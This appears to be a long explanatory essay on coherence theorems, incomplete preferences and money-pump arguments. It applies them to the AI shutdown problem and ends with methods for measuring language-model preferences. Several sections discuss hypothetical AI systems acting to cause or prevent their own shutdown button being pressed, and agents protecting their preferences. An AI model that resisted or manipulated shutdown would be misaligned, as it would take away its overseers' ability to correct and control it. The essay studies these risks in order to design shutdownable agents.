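The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives show which preferences an expected-utility maximizer can have, but they don't cover dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results show that an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability can lose money for certain, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, showing that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's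 preferences are complete and transitive.

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley, states the premise as a precise conjecture about games and then refutes it. In its counterexample, a whole number is kept secret, and the player can either name a number or walk away with nothing. She loses if she names the secret number and wins if she names any other.

Walking away isn't dominated, because any number she names might be the secret one. Yet no expected-utility maximizer would walk away. If losing would lower her utility by a and winning would raise it by b, then naming a number that has probability p of being the secret one changes her expected utility by (1 − p)b − pa. This is positive when p is below b/(a + b). The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some number always has a probability below that threshold.

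The player's preferences between losing, walking away and winning have no gaps, so the example makes a different point from Thornley's. It also relies on there being infinitely many numbers, and the post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter replied that someone who turns down every good bet because losing is possible must be doing something wrong, even if no other strategy dominates theirs. If that is right, the coherence argument needs a stronger premise than avoiding dominated strategies.

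### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Even without a theorem, there might be a good money pump against agents with gaps. Gustafsson offers one in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He starts with the trap and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may well choose B at the second step, and then the trader has only swapped a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

He then argues that the agent should be cautious and keep A, because giving it up could leave the agent with A−, which is worse, but not with anything it prefers to A. This caution avoids the trap but causes problems in other situations.

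Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza, and a trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay a penny and keep the pizza.
2. Pay two pennies and keep the pizza.
3. Swap the pizza for a mushroom one, free.
4. Swap the pizza for a mushroom one and pay a penny.

If it refuses all four, it keeps its pizza and its money. But suppose it reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it has a gap and so might accept or refuse. If it refuses the third offer, it might end up paying a penny for the mushroom pizza that the third offer would give it for free, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to that pizza. To be cautious, it must accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between paying two pennies for pepperoni and getting mushroom for free. It has a gap here too, so it might accept or refuse. If it refuses the first offer, it might end up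 paying two pennies instead of one, with no prospect of anything it prefers, so it accepts the first offer and pays the penny.

This pump is forcing if the agent must be cautious and ignore what it has already turned down. Gustafsson calls the second assumption *decision-tree separability*, and an agent with a memory can reject it. If such an agent had refused a free mushroom pizza at the third offer, it would not pay a penny for one at the fourth. It therefore knows that it can refuse every offer and keep its pizza for free, so it has no reason to pay at the first offer. A veto committee that votes on whole plans also avoids paying, because both members would rather refuse every offer than pay a penny.

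Gustafsson defends separability by treating past options as sunk costs. Once A is gone, he argues, only what the agent can still get should matter. This is persuasive when considering past options would make someone choose what they like less, as it would for the coffee drinker. It is much less persuasive here, because the agent prefers neither remaining option to the other and loses nothing by basing its choice on past options. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument fails if violating one's own tie-breaking rule can be irrational. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also grant that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles.

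His conclusion is also only about rationality. He counts preferences as irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. To predict whether developers will produce AI systems with gaps, we would also need to know how often such situations come up and how large the losses would be.

### Petersen's rule

Thornley's policy deals with options the agent has already turned down. It doesn't stop an agent in the detour from keeping A−. Petersen proposed a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that covers both trees.

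It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first removes every option it likes less than some other option on the menu. It then removes any remaining option it likes exactly as much as one it has removed, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. It may choose any option that remains.

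Bradley's example is a teacher with rough scores for three students.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping scores as too close to call. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English scores overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. She doesn't rank Ann against Carol, because their scores overlap in both. If she has to pick one of the three for a prize, she removes Bob because he ranks below Ann, then Carol because Carol ties with Bob, which leaves Ann. If only Ann and Carol were eligible, she could pick either.

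The teacher's ranking isn't transitive. When preferences are transitive, an option that ties with something worse than A is also worse than A, so the agent removes it at the start and the later steps have no effect. Bradley proved that, for finitely many options, Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose exactly when the preferences are *Suzumura consistent*. Preferences are Suzumura consistent when no cycle of options, each liked at least as much as the next, contains a strict preference. The teacher's ranking and the pizza agent's both meet this condition.

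Petersen applies the rule to plans. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. It lists every plan it can still carry out.
2. It applies Strong Maximality to the list.
3. From the plans that remain, it removes any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier point.
4. It follows any plan still left.

At the second choice in the trap, the plans that end in B and A− both remain after step 2, because the agent prefers neither. At the first choice, A was available, which made A− unacceptable but left B acceptable, so step 3 removes A−. Step 3 applies only between plans where the agent has no preference, so it never makes the agent take something it likes less.

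Petersen proved that nobody can force an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences into a sure loss when the outcomes are certain, even if the agent looks only one step ahead. Petersen also proved that such an agent is opportunistic if it follows Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any continuation that is acceptable later was acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore reach exactly the outcomes that were acceptable at the start.

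The result extends to trees with chance events if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. That condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and fills a box based on the prediction. Petersen showed that the condition isn't needed if the agent combines Petersen's rule with backward reasoning. Combining backward reasoning with Bradley's original rule is not enough, because that rule compares options at one choice without regard to what was available before.

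### Memory and foresight

The planner needs to remember what it has given up. Suppose it gives up A in the trap, intending to take B, and then forgets. It now has only B and A− to choose from, and nothing in its preferences rules out A−. Gustafsson allows agents to remember the past and says only that it shouldn't affect their choices, so *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* isn't quite right that he takes this kind of forgetfulness for granted. But an agent that couldn't remember the past would be in the position he describes.

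The memory can be small. If the agent prefers one rejected option to another, it can forget the worse one, because anything worse than that is also worse than the better one. An agent could do without memory by always settling gaps the same way, for example in favor of mushrooms, but it would then choose exactly as if it had a complete ranking.

Thornley's proof applies only to agents that know which options will come later. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagined a woman without this knowledge who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, refuses them all because of Thornley's policy, and never marries. If she would rather have married the first suitor than stay single, the policy also forbids staying single, so she has no permitted choice left.

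Thornley replies that in such cases we should blame the loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. Petersen supports this with an example in which an agent can take A or go down a path that it thinks leads only to B. It takes A, then learns that the path also led to an improved version of A. An agent that was indifferent between A and B could have made the same mistake, so complete preferences would not have prevented it.

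This seems right as a defense of gaps, but it limits how far the results apply to real agents, because people and machines rarely know every offer they will get and usually can't count on holding an option until the end.

### Whether the rule fills the gaps

If an agent gives up A for B and then refuses A−, it acts as if it preferred B to A−. Some readers therefore asked whether Thornley's policy turns an agent with gaps into one without them. Thornley answered that it does so only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

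Wentworth raised a stronger version of this objection against Petersen. He had in mind the *shutdown problem*, which is to design a capable AI system that neither prevents people from switching it off nor tries to get itself switched off. Thornley hopes to solve it by giving the system gaps between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, so that it won't give anything up to change the time. But as Wentworth understood Petersen's rule, the agent fills all its gaps at the start by picking a plan, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this reading, if the plan is one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent will stop people from pressing it.

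Petersen replied with Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay. This doesn't mean that it prefers hay, and it might go to the water next time.

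No complete ranking predicts what the agent will do across different menus, either. It would have to treat the gap between A and B as a tie, and so predict that the agent will take B after a slight improvement to B, but in the sweetening test the agent might still take A.

Petersen also considered agents whose decision tree grows in ways they had not imagined. If the new choices involve only the old options, the agent remains as free as it was. If new options appear, it can lose some of its freedom, as when it has swapped A for B and then unexpectedly gets an offer of A−. The loss is limited if the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options within a class but no two from different classes. At least as many options as there are classes then always remain open to it, because it can still choose freely among the best of each. The pizza agent's options don't fall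 into such classes once the menu includes a pizza with both toppings, because it can compare that pizza with pepperoni and with mushroom but can't compare those two with each other.

These replies show that an agent can be opportunistic and still have gaps. They don't fully answer Wentworth, who also asked whether the agent would ever spend resources to move from one side of a gap to the other. It would in the detour, because the only way from A− to A leads through B, and an agent that never crosses a gap must pass up the gain. If the button is pressed in B but not in A− or A, an opportunistic agent will make sure the button gets pressed. Petersen agreed that his rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions, and Petersen had not yet worked out how they combine with his rule.

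### Gaps and gambles

Gambles create another difficulty, which the philosopher Caspar Hare called *opaque sweetening* in 2010. Suppose the pizza agent can choose between two gambles on a fair coin, and a dollar is too little to settle its choice between pepperoni and mushroom.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | pepperoni | mushroom |
| Sweetened gamble | mushroom and $1 | pepperoni and $1 |

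Whichever way the coin lands, the agent will not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain one's, which suggests that it may choose either gamble. But the sweetened gamble offers the same chance of each pizza plus a dollar, which suggests that the agent should choose it. Bales, Cohen and Handfield defended the first view. Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), and Francis and Gustafsson defend the second.

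Francis and Gustafsson add a third gamble, which gives mushroom on heads and pepperoni on tails. The sweetened gamble gives the same pizza as the third gamble plus a dollar, whichever way the coin lands. The third gamble differs from the plain one only in which side of the coin brings which pizza. If the agent doesn't care about that difference, it is indifferent between the plain and third gambles, so by transitivity it must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

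Francis and Gustafsson use an example about an apple, an orange and some poison to answer a possible objection, that the agent doesn't have to be indifferent. Surely nobody cares whether a coin flip gives the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way around, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. The example then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
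|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping the poison with a fruit, so someone who doesn't care about such swaps is indifferent among all four. But the only difference between gambles 1 and 4 is that the apple and the orange have changed places. She must therefore be indifferent to that swap too, even if she can't compare apples with oranges. The argument assumes that she can ignore any state in which two gambles give the same result.

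An agent that compares gambles one state at a time can also lose money. If it faces the coin a hundred times and always takes the plain gamble, it ends up with about fifty pizzas of each kind, when it could have had about as many of each plus a hundred dollars. It may do even worse if it prefers any gamble that is better in one state and no worse in the others. Suppose A+ is a pepperoni pizza and a dollar.

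| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble Y | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble Z | B | A | A+ |

This agent prefers X to Y because of state 1, Y to Z because of state 2, and Z to X because of state 3. Its preferences form a cycle, so a trader can money-pump it in the same way as the coffee drinker.

A committee of expected-utility maximizers avoids both problems. Suppose it has two members, and each gives its favorite pizza a score of 1, the other pizza 0, and a dollar 0.1. Both expect 0.5 from the plain gamble and 0.6 from the sweetened one, so both prefer the sweetened one. Petersen represents his agents in essentially this way, so his agents would choose it too.

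Even this committee can lose money through the trades it accepts after the coin lands. Suppose it has the plain gamble and a trader offers the sweetened one for 50 cents. Both members expect 0.55 from the deal, so they accept. The coin comes up heads, and they get a mushroom pizza and a dollar. The trader now offers a pepperoni pizza in exchange for both. On tails, he would have offered a mushroom pizza in exchange for the pepperoni pizza and the dollar. In either case, the committee has a gap between what it has and what he offers. If it would accept on both heads and tails, it ends up with what the plain gamble would have given it, less 50 cents.

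Remembering the plain gamble is not enough to prevent this. If the coin lands heads, the committee doesn't prefer that gamble to a certain pepperoni pizza less 50 cents, because the pepperoni member would rather have the pizza. It would be reasonable to plan to accept only on heads, or only on tails. To avoid the loss, the committee has to decide before the toss what it will do in each case, and then stick to its decision.

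## Checking whether subagents would bargain the gaps away

Subagents that can agree on a plan and stick to it can avoid losses, and they can also make deals in which one accepts a trade it dislikes in return for a trade it likes on another occasion. If they keep making such deals, they may give up the vetoes that caused the gaps, and the committee may then act as if it had a single utility function. Wentworth, who had proposed the committee as an alternative to utility maximization, came to expect this of many systems.

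### Soares's argument about sure gains

Wentworth changed his mind after a public debate with Yudkowsky and a conversation the next morning with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wentworth had argued that competition gives systems a strong reason to avoid money pumps but no similar reason to take every sure gain. His evidence was the market in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Suppose an outsider makes this market two offers.

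| | Alice | Bob | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms | Alice |
| Second offer | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms | Bob |
| Both together | gains 2 peppers | no change | nobody |

The market turns down each offer, although the two together would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off.

Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers and Alice would give Bob a pepper, so that each ended up with one more pepper. Wentworth pointed out that this requires a private deal at something other than the market price. Soares thought that traders would try hard to get the chance to make such deals. He also gave a second case, in which Alice and Bob can't trade with each other at all. An outsider will offer either to give Alice a million dollars and take one dollar from Bob, or the reverse, with equal probability. If each vetoes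 any offer that loses them money, neither gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1, or $499,999.50.

Once the offer arrives, one of them could save a dollar by breaking the agreement. Soares believes that sufficiently smart agents would keep it anyway, because they would use a decision theory that requires honoring such agreements. Less reliable agents would need some way to enforce it.

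Wentworth also asked how the pair would decide which deals to make. Anyone's utility function can be rescaled without changing the choices it represents, so "maximize the total" has no definite meaning. Soares agreed that the utility functions don't determine which deals to make, and said the traders would also need some idea of fairness. For example, they might aim for a deal halfway between each one's best and worst, which doesn't depend on the scale.

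Wentworth called this an update to his view, but he didn't think it applied to everything. For example, the pancreas and the thalamus both use the body's energy supply, but they can't negotiate a side deal. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he expected very capable AI systems to be good at both.

### A contract about pizza

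In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea into a general argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, they are two subagents who share a pizza and score it as follows.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But anchovy is David's favorite and John's least favorite, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the others.

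Suppose that 20 percent of the time they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for an anchovy one. Another 60 percent of the time they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers to swap it for a pepperoni one. The rest of the time they get no offer. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they always keep the pizza they have.

They could instead sign a contract under which John always allows the first trade and David allows the second with probability one third. The table covers the occasions when a trade is offered.

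| | End with mushroom | End with anchovy | End with pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Contract | 0% | 60% | 20% |

The first trade adds 20 points to the share of anchovy and the second removes 20, so it stays at 60 percent. Overall, 20 points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Pepperoni is worth one more than mushroom to each man, so each gains 0.2 on average. John loses 1 whenever he gives up mushroom for anchovy, but equally often he gains 2 when David gives up anchovy for pepperoni. David gains 2 from the first trade and loses 1 from the second.

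The contract keeps the share of anchovy fixed, so they don't have to compare how strongly they feel about anchovy. Any two people who prefer pepperoni to mushroom would gain from the contract, whatever they think of anchovy.

Both men would also gain from any contract in which John always allows the first trade and David allows the second with a probability between one in six and two in three. David gets almost all the benefit when the probability is near one in six, and John does when it is near two in three, so they have something to bargain over.

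### From the contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if there are three options A, B and C where the agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of the other two. As in the sweetening test, replacing A with the better option B still leaves a gap with C. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

1. Suppose a committee's preferences are strongly incomplete, and that offers to swap A for C and C for B both sometimes come up.
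2. The members can sign a contract that allows each swap with some probability.
3. They can choose the probabilities so that C comes up exactly as often as before.
4. The contract then only replaces some A with B, which every member likes at least as much and some member prefers.
5. So a committee with strongly incomplete preferences can always improve on its vetoes.

The third step uses the intermediate value theorem, by which a quantity that changes continuously from positive to negative must pass through zero. If the members always allow the first swap and never the second, C becomes more common. If they never allow the first and always allow the second, C becomes less common. They can move gradually between these two arrangements by way of one that always allows both swaps. Somewhere along the way, the share of C must equal its original value. At that point they still always allow at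 least one of the swaps, so the contract does replace some A with B. In the pizza example we can solve for the probability directly, since 60 percent times one third is 20 percent.

An arrangement that the members can't all improve on therefore leaves no strong incompleteness. John and David could draw lots once, when they sign, instead of at every offer. One time in three, they would prefer pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. Otherwise they would prefer both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom, and would refuse to swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

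The second outcome still contains a gap, but a utility function can describe the preferences by assigning 0 to mushroom and 1 to the other two. The same is true of any transitive preferences over finitely many options that aren't strongly incomplete. If the agent has no preference between A and C, and none between C and B, it can't prefer B to A. If both pairs are gaps, preferring B to A would be strong incompleteness, and if the agent is indifferent within either pair, transitivity rules it out. Options with no preference between them can therefore be grouped as equals, and the agent's preferences rank the groups from worst to best. Numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function. Any improvement to an option moves it into a higher group, so a sweetening test could not distinguish the remaining gaps from indifference.

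An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the same conclusion. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an agent that acts for several people and can choose between policies at random. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. If the people share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. In the pizza contract, David's weight is two thirds and John's is one third, so mushroom totals 4/3, while anchovy and pepperoni each total 7/3. An agent with these totals always trades mushroom for either of the other two and is indifferent between them, so it can choose between them by lottery.

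### What the contract requires

John and David both expect pepperoni offers on 60 percent of occasions. If John expected them on only 10 percent, no contract about these two trades would suit both of them. John would sign only if David allowed the second trade more often than John allowed the first, while David would sign only if he could allow it less than two thirds that often.

Other disagreements make a deal more attractive but change the kind of agent that results. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between two people. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. One is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and the other is 90 percent sure that it is green. Each would get 20 from an even split but expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, so both prefer the bet.

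To carry out this bet, the robot has to give more weight to whoever predicted better. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the two people's utilities after seeing the cake can't carry it out, because neither person cares about the color. If the two start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 90 and 10 percent, so giving the first person everything scores 27 and splitting the cake scores 20. The robot still acts like a single maximizer that is unsure which person's beliefs are right and updates on what it sees, but it doesn't have a fixed utility function over divisions of the cake.

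Contracts also have to take few resources to make and enforce. One reader objected that they often take many, and that contracts can fail even when they take none, because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. The theorem shows that no voluntary arrangement can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer does value it more, unless an outsider subsidizes it. Both sides have a reason to misstate their values, so some sales that would benefit both don't happen. Subagents might avoid this by revealing their private information under a contract that controls its use, but the reader expected such contracts to take a lot of resources.

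The objection is weaker in the pizza example than in general. If John and David know each other's rankings and how often the offers come, they know the contract helps both of them, even if each hides how strongly he feels. The theorem applies when they can't be sure that any deal would help both. But even without that uncertainty, either man might hold out for better terms until there is no deal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their conclusion fails if bargaining breaks down.

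Even a successful contract can miss sure gains. Another reader considered offers that arrive at random times, with pepperoni offers three times as common as anchovy offers. Suppose the pair has a mushroom pizza and is offered a swap to anchovy, then a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, it always accepts the first swap but accepts the second only one time in three, so two times in three it misses a sure improvement from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they hadn't tried to find the best contract and only needed to show that some contract beats the vetoes. This is a fair answer, but it means that the argument doesn't establish which utility function the committee will end up with.

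Some theorists doubt that the result has to be a utility function. Scott Garrabrant argues that people who join forces might want to lock in a value such as fairness. John and David might prefer tossing a coin for the topping to letting either man always have his way. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, so Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which such agents satisfy. One critic of this line of thought replied that a merged agent should be Pareto-optimal, since otherwise the parties would choose a better merger. Harsanyi's theorem then applies if they share beliefs and care only about the toppings. If they also care about how they choose the topping, their original scores left out something they value.

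### Thornley's reply

The contract does better than the vetoes because John and David look ahead when they sign it, but when they trade, they compare each offer only with the pizza they have. Thornley objected that agents with gaps don't have to choose so short-sightedly. If they compare whole plans, they will take the anchovy whenever they know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, without a contract or new preferences.

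Thornley presents Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. If an agent foresees the offer of pepperoni, it can get the pepperoni by planning. If it doesn't, it won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley compares the second case to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth and Lorell had a different situation in mind, in which something far-sighted shapes a short-sighted agent's preferences. This could be a designer, evolution, or the training process that adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score. Thornley accepts that gaps might disappear in this way, but he notes that this differs from the coherence argument, in which advanced agents would see for themselves that they had to maximize utility. A far-sighted human designer could also choose to keep the gaps, as Thornley hopes to do in order to make AI systems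 safe to shut down.

He adds that a designer might want to bind a short-sighted agent even if its preferences had no gaps. If many vegetarians are around, the agent might do well to swap pepperoni for mushroom, which it likes less, because it can later trade the mushroom for something it likes more than either. The contract may therefore show more about the value of commitments than about incomplete preferences.

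Whether designers need gaps is a separate dispute. One of the theorems that led Thornley to gaps assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it tries to interfere with its shutdown button, as long as the same things happen afterward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this assumption is unlikely to hold for an agent that cares about respecting human preferences, because interfering after someone has asked it not to is disrespectful in itself.

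### Unpredictable offers

Wentworth answered that Thornley's rule requires the agent to know which offers will come, not just to look ahead. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He thought small decision trees hide this problem by giving most possible trades a probability of zero. He also observed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent never actively prefers to keep its gaps.

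Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the pair has a 40 percent chance of being offered the pepperoni and plans to accept it. Taking the anchovy then gives David an expected score of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, but gives John only 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. John gets 2 from the mushroom pizza, so the pair isn't making a mistake by keeping it. If the chance were above 50 percent, both would expect to gain, and a pair that plans ahead would take the anchovy.

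This works for a single pizza, but the contract covers many. If John and David choose a policy before they know which offers they will get, both do worse by keeping their vetoes than by accepting the contract. A rule that compares whole policies would therefore make them give up the vetoes. By Harsanyi's theorem, any policy that they can't improve for both at once maximizes some weighted sum of their scores. Thornley can accept this, since he holds that his rule already shifts probability toward better outcomes without a contract. But over a long series of offers with known probabilities, his planner may then be hard to distinguish from a utility maximizer.

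One reader concluded that the two would be indistinguishable. Thornley disagreed, because under his rule an agent can trade pepperoni for mushroom, trade back, and then refuse to trade pepperoni for mushroom plus a dollar. An agent with a complete ranking could not do all three.

Thornley also tried to show that a contract sometimes brings no benefit. Suppose an agent must choose between pepperoni and mushroom. Half the time, choosing mushroom leads to an offer of pepperoni and a dollar. The other half, choosing pepperoni leads to an offer of mushroom and a dollar. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. If it chooses pepperoni with probability p, it misses the better offer with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so committing to one topping doesn't help.

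A different commitment does help. Imagine an agent with a pepperoni member and a mushroom member, each of whom values its favorite pizza at 1, the other at 0 and a dollar at 0.1. If they choose the first pizza by a coin toss and veto every later swap, each has an expected value of 0.5. If they instead agree to take the dollar whenever someone offers it, each still gets its favorite half the time, and its expected value rises to 0.55. They would then prefer either pizza with a dollar to either pizza without one, so their preferences are no longer strongly incomplete. Some gaps can survive this contract, but they are harmless because a utility function can treat them as ties.

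Thornley concedes a more worrying point, that an agent has a reason to protect its preferences but not its gaps. Losing a preference would lead it to make choices it now dislikes. But if it fills the gap between pepperoni and mushroom by coming to prefer pepperoni, it will choose pepperoni, which it doesn't mind now. Thornley calls this a serious limitation and has considered two ways around it. Developers might train the agent to value keeping its preferences as they are, though he wouldn't want to rely on that. The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson has also argued that filling a gap often leads the agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad to it now, but Thornley wasn't convinced by the short version of the argument.

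### Which systems could make the contract

Business partners nearly meet the conditions. They can estimate what offers they will get, write a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it. Large financial markets have enforceable contracts too, but thousands of strangers with private information can't easily agree on a joint policy. Wentworth still expects markets, bacteria and most people to fit the weaker standard, that nobody can pump money out of a system, better than they fit utility maximization.

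Organs can't negotiate, but evolution could take the place of the far-sighted designer. It would have to select for the organism's overall success and find changes that benefit one organ on some occasions and another on others. Training could do something similar to a neural network, even if nothing in the network resembles a negotiator.

An AI system might also have gaps without having subagents. The proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* don't require subagents, and Petersen distinguishes a group of negotiators from a single agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth suspects that a single agent would commit itself to whatever the subagents would have agreed on, although he hasn't worked out the mathematics. In the pizza example, he seems to be right about an agent that starts with the veto rule. If it judges gambles by both men's scores, it prefers the contract, which raises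 each score by 0.2. An agent that already plans over whole policies would gain nothing from the commitment.

### Predictions for systems under strong selection

If Wentworth's argument is right, selection for results will remove strong incompleteness from any system that faces a wide mix of offers. He applied this to Thornley's shutdown proposal by imagining one subagent that cares about what happens if someone presses the shutdown button and another about what happens if nobody does. The two could make the same kind of deal as John and David. The system would then try to cause or prevent the button press, depending on which offered more to gain.

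Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, predicts otherwise for agents with the right training. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. He proves that such preferences, together with other conditions, make an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent would not give up anything to change when it gets shut down, even if the change would bring it more of what it otherwise wants.

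Experiments show that training can produce gaps when the reward favors them. Thornley and several coauthors first tried such a reward on simple agents in a single small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained more advanced agents to collect coins in many such grids. In one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, its reward for a coin worth c is

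λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length of life, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short life in the first two rounds gets 0.9 for the best short life in the third and about 1.11 for the best long one. The agent therefore does best to vary its choice, and since it can't remember what it chose before, it has to choose at random.

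The researchers scored *neutrality* by how evenly the agent chose between lengths, and *usefulness* by the share it collected of the coins available at its chosen length. On grids they had never seen, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11 and 18 percent more useful than agents trained simply to collect coins. For *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers fine-tuned two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues report that a fine-tuned language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on written versions of the choice.

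An agent that scores perfectly on both measures by taking each coin half the time averages 3, whereas one that always presses the button gets 4. Selection for total coins would therefore remove this gap, as Wentworth would expect. The experiments also gave the agents no reason to make John and David's kind of deal. The reward compares each coin with the best one available at the chosen length, so pressing the button more often in grids where it leads to a bigger coin doesn't increase the reward.

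## Asking a language model for its preferences and measuring the noise

Cullen and colleagues designed a reward to produce certain preference gaps in their agents, so they knew which gaps to look for. Researchers who study an ordinary language model don't know in advance which gaps to expect. They ask the model to choose between pairs of items and look for patterns in its answers, but the answers also depend on how they ask.

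### The procedure

A typical experiment has five steps.

1. Choose the items to compare.
2. Show the model two items, labeled A and B, and tell it to reply with one of the letters. Do this for every pair.
3. Ask about each pair again in the opposite order.
4. Repeat the questions with different wording and labels.
5. For each pair of items X and Y, estimate p(X, Y), the probability that the model picks X.

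*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this procedure on 23 models. Its 500 items ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Asking about all 124,750 pairs, ten times in each order, would take about 2.5 million questions per model. The researchers therefore began with a random selection of pairs, estimated how much the model valued each item, and then asked mainly about pairs with similar estimated values. This takes fewer questions but concentrates them on near-ties, where answers vary most. Counting the inconsistent answers would therefore exaggerate how inconsistent the model is about a typical pair.

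Mazeika and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wording, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The estimated values stayed highly correlated. But the items are so different that an asteroid impact will rank below a kayak under almost any wording, so correlations can stay high even when close comparisons change a lot.

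Wording made more difference in a narrower experiment. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. When they rewrote the question as a compact table, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell by a factor of 60, while their estimate for Gemma 4 31B barely changed.

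Swapping the items can't separate a bias toward the first position from a bias toward the letter A, because whichever item comes first is still labeled A. Researchers have to change the labels as well to separate the two. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference.

### Samples and token probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is

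P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. If researchers can see the logits, they can ask a question once and calculate the exact probabilities of A and B. If the company that runs the model hides them, researchers have to ask repeatedly and count. Buchanan and Foster asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 to 50 times.

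Counting answers adds sampling error. A model that picks X over Y 60 percent of the time still has a 13 percent chance of picking Y more often than X in 20 answers. With hundreds of pairs, many of the close ones will be ranked in the wrong order.

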